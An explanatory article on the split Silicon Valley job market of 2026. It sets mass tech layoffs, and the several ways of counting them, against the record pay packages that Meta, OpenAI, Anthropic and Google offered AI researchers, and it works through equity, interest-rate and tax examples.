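# Silicon Valley's split job market of 2026: laid-off tech workers and highly paid AI specialists

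## The two groups, and how tech layoffs and tech pay are counted

In 2026, technology companies in and around San Francisco were cutting thousands of jobs, while a few of them offered AI specialists unprecedented pay packages. An AI specialist is someone hired to build, train or deploy AI models, not someone who uses AI tools in another job. A tech worker is anyone a technology company employs, including salespeople, designers, support staff and managers as well as engineers. Silicon Valley is strictly the southern part of the Bay Area (the nine counties around San Francisco Bay), but people often use the name for the whole tech region.

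In May 2026, the Los Angeles Times article *AI, layoffs and the worsening job market for California tech workers* described "a tiny group of employees" whose AI skills had brought them record pay, and California tech workers who had lost their jobs in several years of mass layoffs and could not find new ones. Many of the laid-off workers had polished their résumés and reached final interviews but received no offer, because employers had become choosier. Some had accepted lower pay or left the industry, and others had gone back to study, started companies or retired.

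Most tech workers belong to neither group. They have jobs and earn ordinary tech pay, which is high compared with other industries but far below the packages in the headlines. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had 78,865 workers in December 2025, according to a separate Los Angeles Times (2026) report, and cut about a tenth of them in spring 2026. Beth Kowitt, in The Straits Times' *Meta is ushering in the era of the K-shaped company* (2026), divided workers differently, separating the people at the top of the AI hierarchy in the big tech companies from everyone else who works there. Kowitt also pointed out that these companies had two tiers of worker long before this divide, since contractors and temporary staff lacked employees' perks and job security. The losing side is much larger in Kowitt's column, where it includes most of the people who still have jobs, than in the Los Angeles Times report,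 where it consists of people out of work.

### Four ways to count lost jobs

The best-known figure comes from Layoffs.fyi, a website that Roger Lee, a startup founder in San Francisco, began as a pandemic project in 2020. Lee records a layoff only if the media have reported it, the company has announced it or it has been verified in some other way, and each entry links to its source. At the time of the Los Angeles Times report, the site's total since 2022 was more than 815,500.

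That total is worldwide and cumulative, and a little over half of it dates from 2022 and 2023. NerdWallet's *Meta to Cut 10% of Workforce in Latest AI-Driven Tech Layoffs* gives the site's totals as 152,922 for 2024 and 122,549 for 2025. CBS News' *Bay Area tech workers feeling the strain amid mounting layoffs* reports that the 2026 figure had passed 92,000 by late April. Lee warns that the numbers are probably too low, since many layoffs never reach the press.

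On the other hand, the site counts layoffs, not people. CBS News interviewed Alejandra Hernandez, who lost a job at Meta in November 2022, found another at a tech company in Utah and lost that one in August 2025. If the site lists both layoffs, Hernandez is in the total twice. The total also includes people who have since found work, so 815,500 is not the number of unemployed tech workers.

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that companies hire to help departing staff find new jobs, publishes a monthly tally of the job cuts that US-based employers say they plan. Its April *Challenger Report* (2026) lists 33,361 technology job cuts for the month and 85,411 since January, a third more than in the same months of 2025. By the end of November, the year's total had reached 178,450, according to that month's report (Blumenfeld, 2026).

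These cuts are plans, and some may never happen. CME Group (2026), which runs futures exchanges, cautions that the tally mixes cuts due soon with cuts due much later, and does not separate layoffs from attrition, where a company leaves a post empty when someone quits. The tally leaves out jobs that a company cuts in small batches over a long period. It includes voluntary severance and buyouts, which made up 9,295 of the cuts in all industries in April. An announcement can come years before the last departure. In November, for example, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said it would shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Fortune (2024) cited this kind of delay to explain how large tech layoffs could coincide with a booming national jobs report.

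The tally may also include jobs outside the United States. Challenger describes the employers as US-based, not the jobs, and Wolf Street's *Low-Fire Low-Hire Job Market, after Massive Overhiring by Big Tech & Others* takes the tally to cover their staff worldwide. Challenger also does not adjust its figures for the time of year. Econbrowser's *Layoff Announcements* (2026) makes that adjustment before comparing them with the government's layoff data. It is therefore safer to compare a month's figure with the same month a year earlier than with the month before.

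Layoffs.fyi's worldwide count of tech layoffs is not always higher than Challenger's count of tech cuts by US-based employers. For 2025, Challenger had counted 153,536 tech cuts by the end of November, well above the 122,549 that Layoffs.fyi recorded for the whole year. In April 2026, Layoffs.fyi's count was slightly higher. Combining figures from the two sources therefore doesn't produce a meaningful trend.

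Tech layoff counts also depend on which employers are classed as tech companies. The Los Angeles Times report mentions roughly 600 people whom General Motors laid off from its information technology department. They may do the same work as people at Google, but a tally by industry would normally count them as car industry layoffs. Challenger also has a separate category for financial technology, so the 700 jobs cut at the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase may well fall outside its technology total.

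WARN notices are narrower and more exact. They are named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act, a 1988 US law. It requires employers with 100 or more employees to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, or of closing a site where 50 or more people will lose their jobs, according to WARN Firehose, a company that collects the filings. California also has its own law. The filings are public and typically give the work site, the number of people and the date.

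WARN notices account for only 1% to 6% of all US layoffs, according to a comparison with the government's monthly survey of employers by Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm. Small employers don't have to file, and a large one can stay below the thresholds if it spreads its cuts out enough. The notices do give early warning, however. *Advance layoff notices and aggregate job loss* (Krolikowski and Lunsford, 2024) found that the number of workers in WARN notices changes before both unemployment insurance claims and the unemployment rate in the same state.

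To measure unemployment, government interviewers survey households and count people as unemployed if they have no job, are available for work and have looked for it in the past four weeks. California's unemployment rate was 5.4% in April 2026, which CBS News called relatively low in a report that also described the tech layoffs. The rate covers every industry, so a bad year in tech may not show up in it.

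It also doesn't show what kind of job a person has. After six months of looking for another tech job, Hernandez turned to running a wedding planning business full-time and so counts as employed. CNN (2026) interviewed Matt Carter, a former project manager at a tech firm in Portland, Oregon, who was thinking of becoming a security guard. If he took that job, he would no longer count as unemployed.

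Unemployment insurance claims, another official series, miss people like Carter, whose benefits had run out. Tom's Hardware (2026) noted that, as of early June, claims had not risen in line with the layoff announcements. This is some evidence against a general jobs crisis, but much weaker evidence about Bay Area tech workers, who are a small share of the people who file.

None of the three layoff counts subtracts hiring, so a company can add thousands to a layoff total without getting smaller. According to Wolf Street, Amazon and Alphabet, Google's parent, have laid people off while hiring others, and their headcount has stayed roughly flat since surging during the pandemic.

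### Meta's 2026 cut in each count

On April 23, 2026, Meta confirmed that it would lay off 10% of its staff, about 8,000 people, on May 20 and leave 6,000 open roles unfilled (Ruwitch, 2026, *Meta will lay off 10% of its staff*, NPR). Different sources give quite different figures for this same decision.

| Count | Meta's cut | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs.fyi | About 8,000 | The announced worldwide total, under the site's rules |
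| Challenger | No separate figure | Part of a monthly total for the technology industry |
| WARN notices, Bay Area | 3,196 | Jobs at Meta's sites there |
| WARN notices, Washington State | 1,395 | Jobs at Seattle-area offices, plus remote staff |
| Official unemployment | No separate figure | People without work and looking, whoever employed them before |

Miami Herald's *Meta to slash thousands more Bay Area jobs* (2026) lists cuts of 2,212 jobs in Menlo Park and 313 in Sunnyvale, plus 671 in Fremont, Burlingame and San Francisco that Meta had disclosed a few days before. These cuts total 3,196. The article's total for the year is 3,715 because it includes 519 jobs from earlier layoffs. The 3,196 figure is a maximum, because Meta told the state that anyone who accepted another post at the company before the separation date would stay.

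Halverson and Boyanton, writing for The Seattle Times, placed all 1,395 of Meta's laid-off Washington employees in King County, which contains Seattle, but 231 of them were remote workers across the state, leaving 1,164 at the offices. Meta cut about 20% of its Washington staff, a larger share than in the company as a whole, according to FOX 13 Seattle's *1,400 Seattle area residents lose jobs amid sweeping Meta layoffs* (2026).

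Together the two sets of notices cover 4,591 jobs. If Meta's figure of 8,000 is right, the other 3,400 or so were in other states, in other countries or at places where the law required no notice. Challenger's April report gives no figure for Meta, so it is unclear how many of the 8,000 it included. If it included all of them, Meta made up nearly a quarter of that month's tech cuts.

Layoff announcements and official job losses also have different dates. Meta announced the cut in April and let the Washington staff go on May 20, but their official separation date was July 22. A surge in announcements in April might therefore not reach the unemployment figures until late summer, and by then some of the people would have found work. The effect would also be too small to notice. California's labor force is close to 20 million, so if all 3,196 laid-off Bay Area employees had become unemployed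 on the same day, the state's unemployment rate would have risen by less than 0.02 percentage points.

The 6,000 unfilled roles don't count as layoffs because nobody held them, but they may have mattered more than the 8,000 layoffs to someone looking for a job at Meta.

### Salary, bonus and equity

Tech pay is also harder to count than it looks. It usually has three parts: a salary, a yearly bonus and equity, a stake in the company. The most common form of equity at large companies is the restricted stock unit (RSU), a promise of shares that become the employee's own in instalments, usually over four years. This schedule is called vesting. According to Recruiting News Network, fewer than half of the industry's pay packages once included RSUs, but they later became a leading perk.

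A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price. It is worth the share price minus that fixed price, or nothing if the share price is lower. Young companies have often paid in options because early employees can get a very low fixed price and gain from all later growth in the share price.

Shares in a private company are hard to sell. After an initial public offering (IPO), the first sale of a company's shares on a stock exchange, employees can usually sell their shares once any waiting period has passed. Some private companies arrange for employees to sell shares to investors before any listing, as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has done. The market value of the shares employees still hold is called paper wealth.

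In a hypothetical offer, a publicly traded company pays a salary of $200,000 a year, no bonus, and $400,000 of RSUs that vest in equal parts over four years. The shares trade at $100 on the day of the offer, so the company promises 4,000 of them, 1,000 a year. That number is fixed, but the value of the shares depends on their price. In this example, the price either stays at $100, or doubles or halves soon after the employee starts and then remains at the new level.

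| Share price | Shares vesting each year | Total pay per year | Total over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 (constant) | $100,000 | $300,000 | $1.2 million |
| $200 (doubled) | $200,000 | $400,000 | $1.6 million |
| $50 (halved) | $50,000 | $250,000 | $1.0 million |

Two people with identical contracts, hired a year apart at different share prices, can therefore earn very different amounts for the same work. Options can end up worthless more easily than RSUs. With 4,000 options at a fixed price of $100 instead of the RSUs, the employee would gain $400,000 if the share price doubled, but nothing if it halved or stayed the same. The 4,000 RSUs would still be worth $200,000 if the price halved.

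A newspaper could accurately describe the job in this example as a $300,000 job or as a $1.2 million package, but neither figure is certain on the day the employee signs. The larger the share of equity in an offer, the more the reported figure depends on a guess about the stock market.

Someone who loses such a job usually loses unvested shares as well as the salary. An RSU vests only if the employee is still at the company on the vesting date, which is how companies use it to keep people. When the employment ends, the unvested shares are normally forfeited, even if the company ended it, unless the severance terms provide otherwise. Someone laid off from the invented job after exactly two years would keep 2,000 shares and forfeit the other 2,000. The forfeited shares would be worth $200,000 at a constant price and $400,000 at the doubled price, so the loss is greatest at the companies whose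 shares have risen most. The official separation date can also matter, because shares due to vest before it normally still do. A new employer may well match the old salary, but it will grant shares at the current price and on a new vesting schedule.

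## 2020 to 2024: the hiring surge and the first mass layoffs

Tech companies hired rapidly during the pandemic, when people shopped, met and entertained themselves online. Meta and Amazon each roughly doubled their staff within three years.

| Employees at year-end | 2019 | Peak | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 44,942 | 86,482 (2022) | 67,317 | 78,865 |
| Amazon | 798,000 | 1,608,000 (2021) | 1,525,000 | 1,576,000 |

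The Meta figures come from TickerLeague, a company data site, and the Amazon figures come from Richter (2026), *Despite 4 Years of Mass-Layoffs at Alphabet & Amazon, Headcount Rose*. Meta's peak headcount figure is somewhat too high because it still includes most of the 11,000 people Meta had laid off that November.

Including Amazon distorts totals of tech hiring and layoffs because most of its staff work in warehouses and delivery. fDi Intelligence found that the ten companies with the largest cuts had added about 875,000 people since 2019 and were cutting about 90,000, or roughly a tenth as many. Amazon alone had added 728,000 and was cutting 18,000, according to a New York Times tally reprinted in the Oman Observer as *Layoffs at tech giants reverse small part of a pandemic hiring spree* (2023). The other nine had therefore added roughly 147,000 people and were cutting 72,000, so their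 first layoffs reversed nearly half of their hiring.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the fullest explanation of why the hiring stopped. Revenue had jumped when the pandemic moved shopping online, and in *Mark Zuckerberg's Message to Meta Employees* (2022) he admitted that he had expected the faster growth to last and had invested accordingly. Online shopping then fell back to its earlier trend, while a weaker economy, more competition and the loss of data for targeting ads also hurt revenue. "I got this wrong," Zuckerberg wrote. Two months later, in *A difficult decision to set us up for the future*, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, announced 12,000 job cuts and said the company had "hired for a different economic reality". Microsoft, which was cutting 10,000 jobs, said its customers were trying to get more out of their digital spending.

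Not every early layoff fits this explanation. Twitter laid off about half of its 7,500 staff in November 2022, after Elon Musk bought it (Fortune, 2023). Investors also contributed to the cuts. They had been pressing Google to curb its spending (Love, Alba and Bergen, 2023), and Meta's 2023 results showed how much restraint could raise profit. Meta's revenue rose 16% that year while its costs rose only 1%, and its net profit rose 69%, to $39.1 billion. It ended the year with 22% fewer employees than it had at the start (Meta, 2024).

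The first people laid off received fairly generous severance. Meta and Google both offered US staff at least 16 weeks' pay plus two weeks for each year of service. Meta also let everyone it laid off keep the shares due to vest that month, and Google brought forward at least 16 weeks of vesting.

### Why higher interest rates led to job cuts

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised interest rates 11 times in about 18 months. According to KSJD (2023), a public radio station, rates rose from almost zero to their highest level in 22 years.

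Higher rates matter to tech companies because they lower the value investors place on future profits. A dollar today is worth more than a dollar in ten years because it can earn interest in a safe bond. If the interest rate is r, a profit of C that arrives in n years is worth C / (1 + r)^n today. The table applies this formula to a profit of $100 million.

| Profit arrives in | Value today at 2% | Value today at 6% | Fall in value |
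|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | $98.0 million | $94.3 million | 4% |
| 10 years | $82.0 million | $55.8 million | 32% |
| 20 years | $67.3 million | $31.2 million | 54% |

The rise in rates barely reduces the present value of next year's profit, but it cuts the present value of a profit 20 years away by more than half. Many tech companies earn little now and promise large profits later, so their shares fall most. In the six months from November 2021, a Vanguard fund of fast-growing companies lost about 27%, while its fund of cheaper, steadier ones lost 3.4%, according to Full Stack Economics' *Rising interest rates are hammering tech stocks*. Fear of a recession may explain part of that gap.

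The same arithmetic applies to hiring. Suppose a company could pay a team of engineers $70 million today to build a product that will bring in $100 million in ten years. At a 2% interest rate, that $100 million is worth $82 million today, so the project gains $12 million. At 6%, it is worth about $56 million, so the project loses $14 million. Cancelling the project then makes sense even though the engineers are as good as before, and it saves $70 million immediately. Evan Rawley of the University of Connecticut said in Marketplace's *Rising interest rates pack a punch for tech companies* (2022) that investors become "less patient for future cash flows".

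Higher rates also make borrowing more expensive, and a lower share price makes paying staff in shares more expensive, because the company must promise more shares to offer the same value. Start-ups that depend on investors' money are affected quickly by all of this. The big tech companies were safer; Meta, for example, ended 2022 with $40.7 billion in cash and securities and $9.9 billion of long-term debt.

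Interest rates explain the start of the layoffs better than their length. By autumn 2025, rates were falling and tech shares had recovered, but hiring was still far from normal, according to *California Keeps Losing Tech Jobs*, an analysis by the economics newsletter Apricitas.

### Section 174: the tax rule on software development

A tax change in 2022 also made developers more expensive to employ, at least in the short run. Section 174 of the US tax code covers research costs, including software development. Companies could once deduct these costs from their taxable income in the year they spent the money. For tax years beginning after 2021, a 2017 law required them to spread the deduction over five years for work done in the United States and 15 years for work abroad, as Aprio's *The One Big Beautiful Bill Makes Domestic R&E Expenditures Deductible Again* explains. The first year counted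 as only half a year, so $1 million of US development gave a first-year deduction of about $100,000, according to a worked example from the vendor Ricerca.

A hypothetical company earns $1.2 million in 2022, spends $1 million on developers and has no other costs. The federal tax rate on corporate profits is 21%.

| Rule | First-year deduction | Taxable profit | Tax | Cash left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
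| Before 2022 | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $42,000 | $158,000 |
| From 2022, US developers | $100,000 | $1,100,000 | $231,000 | −$31,000 |
| From 2022, foreign developers | $33,000 | $1,167,000 | $245,000 | −$45,000 |

If its developers are in the US, the company owes $231,000 in tax on a profit of $200,000. It will get the rest of the deduction later, but if it earns and spends the same amounts every year, its yearly tax bill won't return to $42,000 until the sixth year. By then it will have paid $525,000 more than under the old rule.

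Congress reversed the rule for US work in July 2025. For tax years beginning after 2024, companies can again deduct domestic software development costs immediately, but they must still spread the cost of foreign work over 15 years, according to PwC (2025). They can also deduct their remaining domestic costs from 2022 to 2024 over one or two years, which would be $2.1 million for the company in the example. Small businesses, generally those with average yearly receipts of $31 million or less, can apply the new rule back to 2022 (Britton, 2025, *What will be the impact of Section 174 in 2026?*).

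The tax rule probably hurt small companies with little cash the most, but it is a weak explanation for the layoffs as a whole. Neither Zuckerberg nor Pichai mentioned it, and employers announced more tech job cuts in 2026, after the reversal, than in 2025.

### California's tech jobs, with and without Hollywood

Interest rates and federal taxes were the same in every state, but California did worse than the others. Its tech employment grew 3% to 4% a year faster than the rest of the country's until 2019, but has grown 3% to 4% slower since 2021, according to Apricitas. The state gained 60,000 tech jobs between the start of 2020 and mid-2022, then lost 71,000 over the next three years. Its share of US tech jobs fell from nearly 19% before the pandemic to nearly 16%, and Florida, Texas and Washington apparently benefited most. Apricitas blames California's expensive housing and energy.

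The jobs that stayed were the better-paid ones. Californians still receive nearly a third of all US tech wages and benefits.

A later count, in Advisor Perspectives' *Is California a Harbinger of the AI Job Disruption?* (2026), is worse: California lost 107,900 jobs, or 11%, in six tech industries after August 2022. In both counts, the decline began before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI tools can't have started it.

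Information, the official sector that covers most tech companies, has had some of the largest job losses in California since mid-2022, according to the Public Policy Institute of California (PPIC). But the sector also includes Hollywood, so the table uses government job figures to take film out. The figures are yearly averages from *All Employees*, a series in the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED database, and from the matching series for film and sound recording.

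| California jobs, thousands | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 | Change, 2022 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All information | 567.2 | 617.6 | 527.5 | −90.1 (−15%) |
| Film and sound recording | 158.0 | 172.3 | 123.3 | −49.0 (−28%) |
| Everything else | 409.2 | 445.3 | 404.2 | −41.1 (−9%) |

Film had little more than a quarter of the jobs in 2022 but accounted for over half of the losses. Hollywood had its own troubles, including the writers' and actors' strikes of 2023 and the move of productions to other places, as Darmiento, in *From Silicon Valley to Hollywood*, reported. California's share of US film jobs had been shrinking long before the pandemic. It was about 45% in the 1990s and is now below 30%, according to the FRED Blog's *Is California losing its dominance in the film industry?*

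"Everything else" still includes industries outside tech, such as telecommunications, broadcasting and traditional publishing, and it leaves out computer systems design, which official statistics put under business services. In FRED's figures, software publishing jobs in California fell 13%, from 116,900 in August 2022 to 102,200 in September 2025, though the industry classification changed in between. A loss of about a tenth is therefore a better estimate for tech alone than the 15% for the whole information sector.

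Even these figures may change. The Legislative Analyst's Office reported in *California Economy and Taxes* that the state's monthly job survey overestimated job creation by about 150,000 between March and June 2024.

### What people expected in 2023 and 2024

The usual view at the time was that companies had overhired and were cutting back. "What we're looking at in tech jobs is a correction," Brooke Armour, who runs a California business group's research center, told CalMatters (2024). In March 2024, the Los Angeles Times' *AI a job killer?* suggested that the correction might end soon. It also predicted that many laid-off tech workers would retrain fairly quickly for jobs in AI. Some of the skills they would need, such as programming languages and databases for building AI models, might take an IT worker only weeks to learn.

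The first half of this forecast was reasonably accurate. Outside film, California's information sector lost about 18,000 jobs in 2023 and 19,000 in 2024 but only 4,000 in 2025, which is roughly the pattern expected in a correction. That left the sector slightly smaller than in 2019. Job cuts announced by US tech companies also fell, from 102,391 in the first quarter of 2023 to 37,097 in the first quarter of 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bay Area tech workers thought their jobs were safe*.

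But the layoffs never stopped, and over-hiring explained them less well each year. Poleg's *The Post-Hiring-Boom Scorecard* found that only two of the five largest tech companies had fewer employees at the end of 2025 than at their peak. A company that is back at its record size and still laying people off presumably has reasons other than past over-hiring. Economists interviewed in April 2025 pointed to stricter performance measurement, the shift of money into AI, and uncertainty over tariffs and immigration.

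AI jobs did appear, as the retraining forecast had predicted. In February 2024, US job postings that mentioned AI were up 13% on a year earlier, while software development postings were down by more than 30%. But AI postings were still a tiny fraction of the total, far too few to absorb everyone who had been laid off. Many employers also wanted more expertise than a few weeks of study could provide. Debparna Pratiher, co-founder of an AI start-up, told the Los Angeles Times in the same article that engineers with deep experience in machine learning were hard to find. Laid-off workers also faced competition from new graduates. *College grads struggle to find work at Google, Amazon, and Meta* (Brice, 2024) reports that by October 2024 some students at the University of California, Berkeley were taking extra AI courses because ordinary tech jobs had become so hard to get.

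Employers did not always retrain the people they already had. In July 2024 the software company Intuit announced that it would lay off 1,800 people, about a tenth of its staff, and hire another 1,800, partly to speed up its work on AI. It said 1,000 of those leaving had not met expectations. In February, Meta had told investors that it would start adding staff again and expected its workforce to shift further toward "higher-cost technical roles".

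## 2025 to 2026: the bidding for AI researchers

In the summer of 2025, Meta began offering a few AI researchers more than a hundred times what its other research staff earned. Its new AI model, Llama 4, had flopped that spring, and Mark Zuckerberg set out to rebuild the company's whole AI organization (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence*). He made a list of researchers to recruit and visited some at home, sometimes bringing homemade soup, according to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*. Most of the researchers worked at rival frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Those who accepted joined a new unit, Meta Superintelligence Labs.

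### Meta's offers

The best-known figure came from Meta's competitor OpenAI. In mid-June 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said on the podcast *Uncapped* that Meta had offered many OpenAI employees "$100 million signing bonuses" and even more than that in yearly pay. He did not name the employees, and in the longer extract that Tom's Hardware published, he added that none of OpenAI's best people had accepted so far. Meta soon hired at least two well-known OpenAI researchers, Jason Wei and Hyung Won Chung.

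Meta denied Altman's account. Its spokesperson, Andy Stone, said people had "misrepresented" its pay packages "all over the place", according to *Meta Lures Talent With Sky-High Pay*. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a small number of leadership roles commanded a premium. Fortune (2025) noted that other reports doubted the signing bonuses, which are usually cash for joining rather than shares that still have to vest, but agreed that Meta was offering a great deal of money. The same article put the median pay of a research scientist at Meta at around $400,000 a year, so $100 million would equal about 250 years of pay at that rate.

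Bloomberg reported that Meta had agreed to pay Ruoming Pang, who ran Apple's work on AI models, $200 million over several years. Apple did not try to match the offer.

Meta offered Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher who had co-founded the Seattle start-up Vercept, about $250 million over four years, The New York Times reported. The offer consisted of stock and cash, with up to $100 million possible in the first year, according to Storyboard18. Deitke had turned down $125 million, and Meta doubled the offer after he met Zuckerberg, according to Asianet Newsable.

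The largest and most disputed of the reported offers was to Andrew Tulloch, who spent 11 years at Meta, moved to OpenAI and then co-founded Thinking Machines Lab. Zuckerberg tried to buy the start-up, which is led by OpenAI's former technology chief, Mira Murati. When Murati refused, he approached more than a dozen of its employees, according to a Reuters story on WDEZ. The Wall Street Journal reported that Tulloch's package could have reached $1.5 billion over at least six years, but only "with top bonuses and extraordinary stock performance" (as quoted by Boss Hunting). Stone called this description "inaccurate and ridiculous" and said that any package depended on the share price rising.

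That disagreement could stem partly from different assumptions about the future share price. Tulloch declined the offer but joined Meta a few months later for an undisclosed sum.

| Recipient | Reported value | Period | Average per year | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed OpenAI staff | $100 million bonus, plus yearly pay | Not given | Over $100 million | Meta denied it |
| Ruoming Pang | $200 million | Several years | Unclear | Accepted |
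| Matt Deitke | About $250 million | Four years | $62.5 million | Accepted |
| Andrew Tulloch | Up to $1.5 billion | At least six years | Up to $250 million | Meta disputed it; Tulloch declined |

The averages are only a rough guide, because Deitke's package could pay much more in the first year than in later years, and Tulloch might never have received most of his maximum.

### What became of the recruits

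By the end of August 2025, Ethan Knight had already left TBD Lab, the core team of Meta's new AI unit, and two other recruits, Avi Verma and Rishabh Agarwal, had reportedly never started there, according to *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* (2025). Meta had also paused hiring for the unit, except for critical posts, while it planned its 2026 staffing.

Tulloch stayed at Meta for less than a year. Albergotti (2026) broke the news in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta* on September 9, 2026, adding that Tulloch had delayed leaving until Meta launched Muse, its AI assistant. The Wall Street Journal then reported that Tulloch was going to Anthropic, but neither company had confirmed the move when TNW published *Andrew Tulloch, Meta’s star AI recruit, is leaving*. If the final terms resembled the 2025 offer and the shares vested evenly over six years,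 Tulloch gave up more than five-sixths of the total. He would have given up much less under a deal weighted toward the first year, like Deitke's.

Much less is public about Deitke's time at Meta. Deitke told GeekWire on joining that the project was "the most exciting bet" in technology. Meta had hired Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, to lead its AI work, and he was still running TBD Lab in September 2026.

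Meta also kept recruiting, hiring five founding members of Thinking Machines in spring 2026 and another co-founder, Luke Metz, in August, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026). Metz had left the start-up and returned to OpenAI before Meta hired him. Barret Zoph, another co-founder, also returned to OpenAI and then joined Google, according to 凤凰网's *曾获扎克伯格15亿美元offer，这位明星AI研究员宣布离开Meta* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's reporting. The same few people can therefore appear several times in a year's hiring news.

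### How rivals responded

OpenAI responded mainly with stock. In financial data it showed investors, its stock-based pay for 2025 came to about $1.5 million per employee, across roughly 4,000 people. That was about 34 times the average at 18 other large tech companies in the year before each went public, according to *OpenAI Is Paying Employees More Than Any Major Tech Startup in History*, a Wall Street Journal article.

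OpenAI's average stock compensation of $1.5 million per employee implies a total of about $6 billion. That total equaled 46% of the company's revenue, compared with 15% at Google and 6% at Facebook before they went public, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's stock compensation averages $1.5 million per employee*. The average doesn't show what a typical employee received, however. If 100 researchers had received $20 million each, the other 3,900 people would have averaged about $1 million.

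OpenAI also dropped a rule that made new employees wait six months before any equity vested, and in August 2025 it paid one-time bonuses to selected researchers and engineers, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Sets Record With $1.5 Million Average Stock Grants Per Employee*. Some retention bonuses reached $1.5 million.

Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive but does less to keep people. Suppose a new employee receives $6 million of shares that vest monthly over four years, or $125,000 a month. If they left after five months, they would get nothing under the six-month rule but $625,000 without it. A company that vests shares quickly needs to give people another reason to stay, such as a bonus they must repay if they quit or a new grant every year.

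Google took a similar approach, giving some DeepMind researchers special stock awards that vested faster than usual to stop Meta and others from hiring them away, according to *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts* (Kahn, 2026).

Large companies can also hire people from a start-up by making a deal with it. The deal compensates the start-up's investors, who would otherwise lose the founders and get nothing. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion to license the technology of the chatbot start-up Character.AI, and the start-up's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel de Freitas, returned to Google. Shazeer left for OpenAI in June 2026. Kan and colleagues describe Meta's $14.3 billion investment in Scale AI in 2025 as a way to hire Wang and Scale's best people. Neither sum was only for staff, since Google also got a license and Meta got a stake in Scale.

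### From Google to Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic gained the most from these moves. John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-prediction system AlphaFold, left Google DeepMind for Anthropic within days of Shazeer's departure. Two AlphaFold colleagues, Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel, followed. Haranas (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026* that Anthropic also hired Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, and Eric Boyd, who had led Microsoft's AI platform.

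The recruiting extended to people who build the hardware. Anthropic hired Salek, a Google chip veteran, for its computing team in August, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Taps Google Chip Veteran as Part of Push Into Hardware* (2026). By October it had also hired Google's head of data center design, according to Udinmwen's *Google is losing veteran infrastructure talent to Anthropic* (2026).

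Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks research and engineering staff, found that 25% of those who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026 went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI, according to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). DeepMind was still hiring more of these staff than it lost, but the ratio had dropped from about 12 hires per departure in spring 2023 to about two.

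| Lab | Hires per departure | Yearly growth in research and engineering staff |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | About 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | Not given |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

These ratios exaggerate the differences in loyalty, because a fast-growing company makes more hires per departure even if its staff are no more loyal. If every lab lost 10% of its staff each year, Anthropic would still make 16 hires per departure at the growth rates in the table, and DeepMind fewer than four. DeepMind's actual ratio is even lower, so slower growth alone doesn't explain it.

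People who know DeepMind disagree about how far money explains the departures. Current and former employees told Nolan that the reasons included cash offers, low morale, frustration with Google's position in the AI race and shares in companies about to go public. TechFinitive's *View from the Valley* emphasizes the shares. Kahn doubts that money explains the two most famous exits, since Shazeer was already very rich and Jumper seemed to care more about science. According to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned staff that more and more recruits were coming for the money and not the mission.

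By November 2026, Anthropic's staff were costing it more than $100,000 per person per month, or over $1.2 million a year, according to *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (Hale, 2026).

### Why the price is so high

A standard economic explanation for pay like this comes from Sherwin Rosen of the University of Chicago. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), he argued that small differences in talent become large differences in income when two conditions hold. First, customers don't regard several mediocre performers as a replacement for one excellent one. A patient would pay far more than 10% extra for a surgeon who is 10% more likely to save lives. Second, one person can serve a huge market at little extra cost, as a singer does with a recording. The best performer then captures much of the market.

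Training an AI model means running many thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. A better method gets the same result with less computing, so the value of the same research grows in proportion to the lab's training budget. If a researcher makes a $10 billion budget 1% more efficient, the lab saves about $100 million.

| Training budget | Value of a 1% improvement | Value of 1% over a rival's 0.9% |
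|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $1 million | $100,000 |
| $1 billion | $10 million | $1 million |
| $10 billion | $100 million | $10 million |

The last column is the better guide to pay. With a $10 billion budget, a lab that could hire someone almost as good for $1 million should pay the better researcher no more than $11 million, even though the improvement is worth $100 million. To justify a nine-figure package, the lab has to believe that the next-best candidate is much worse or that the improvement will be valuable in more than one way. The second belief is reasonable, because a better method can be reused in later training runs and may give the lab a better product months before its rivals.

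Pay in the industry has risen as it has grown. DeepMind's staff cost about $345,000 each in 2014, when Google bought it, according to a New York Times estimate, and top pay in the field was around $500,000 by 2017. Even today's record packages are small compared with spending on chips and buildings. Meta plans to spend more than $600 billion over three years, according to MediaPost, or about $200 billion a year. Deitke's average pay of $62.5 million a year is 0.03% of that.

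A researcher's pay depends on competition between employers as well as on the value of the work. If only one lab needed a particular researcher, it could offer just a little more than the person's next-best job and keep the rest of the gain. If two labs bid, the offer rises to roughly the most the losing lab would pay. Meta's arrival as an aggressive bidder could therefore raise pay sharply even though nobody had become more productive.

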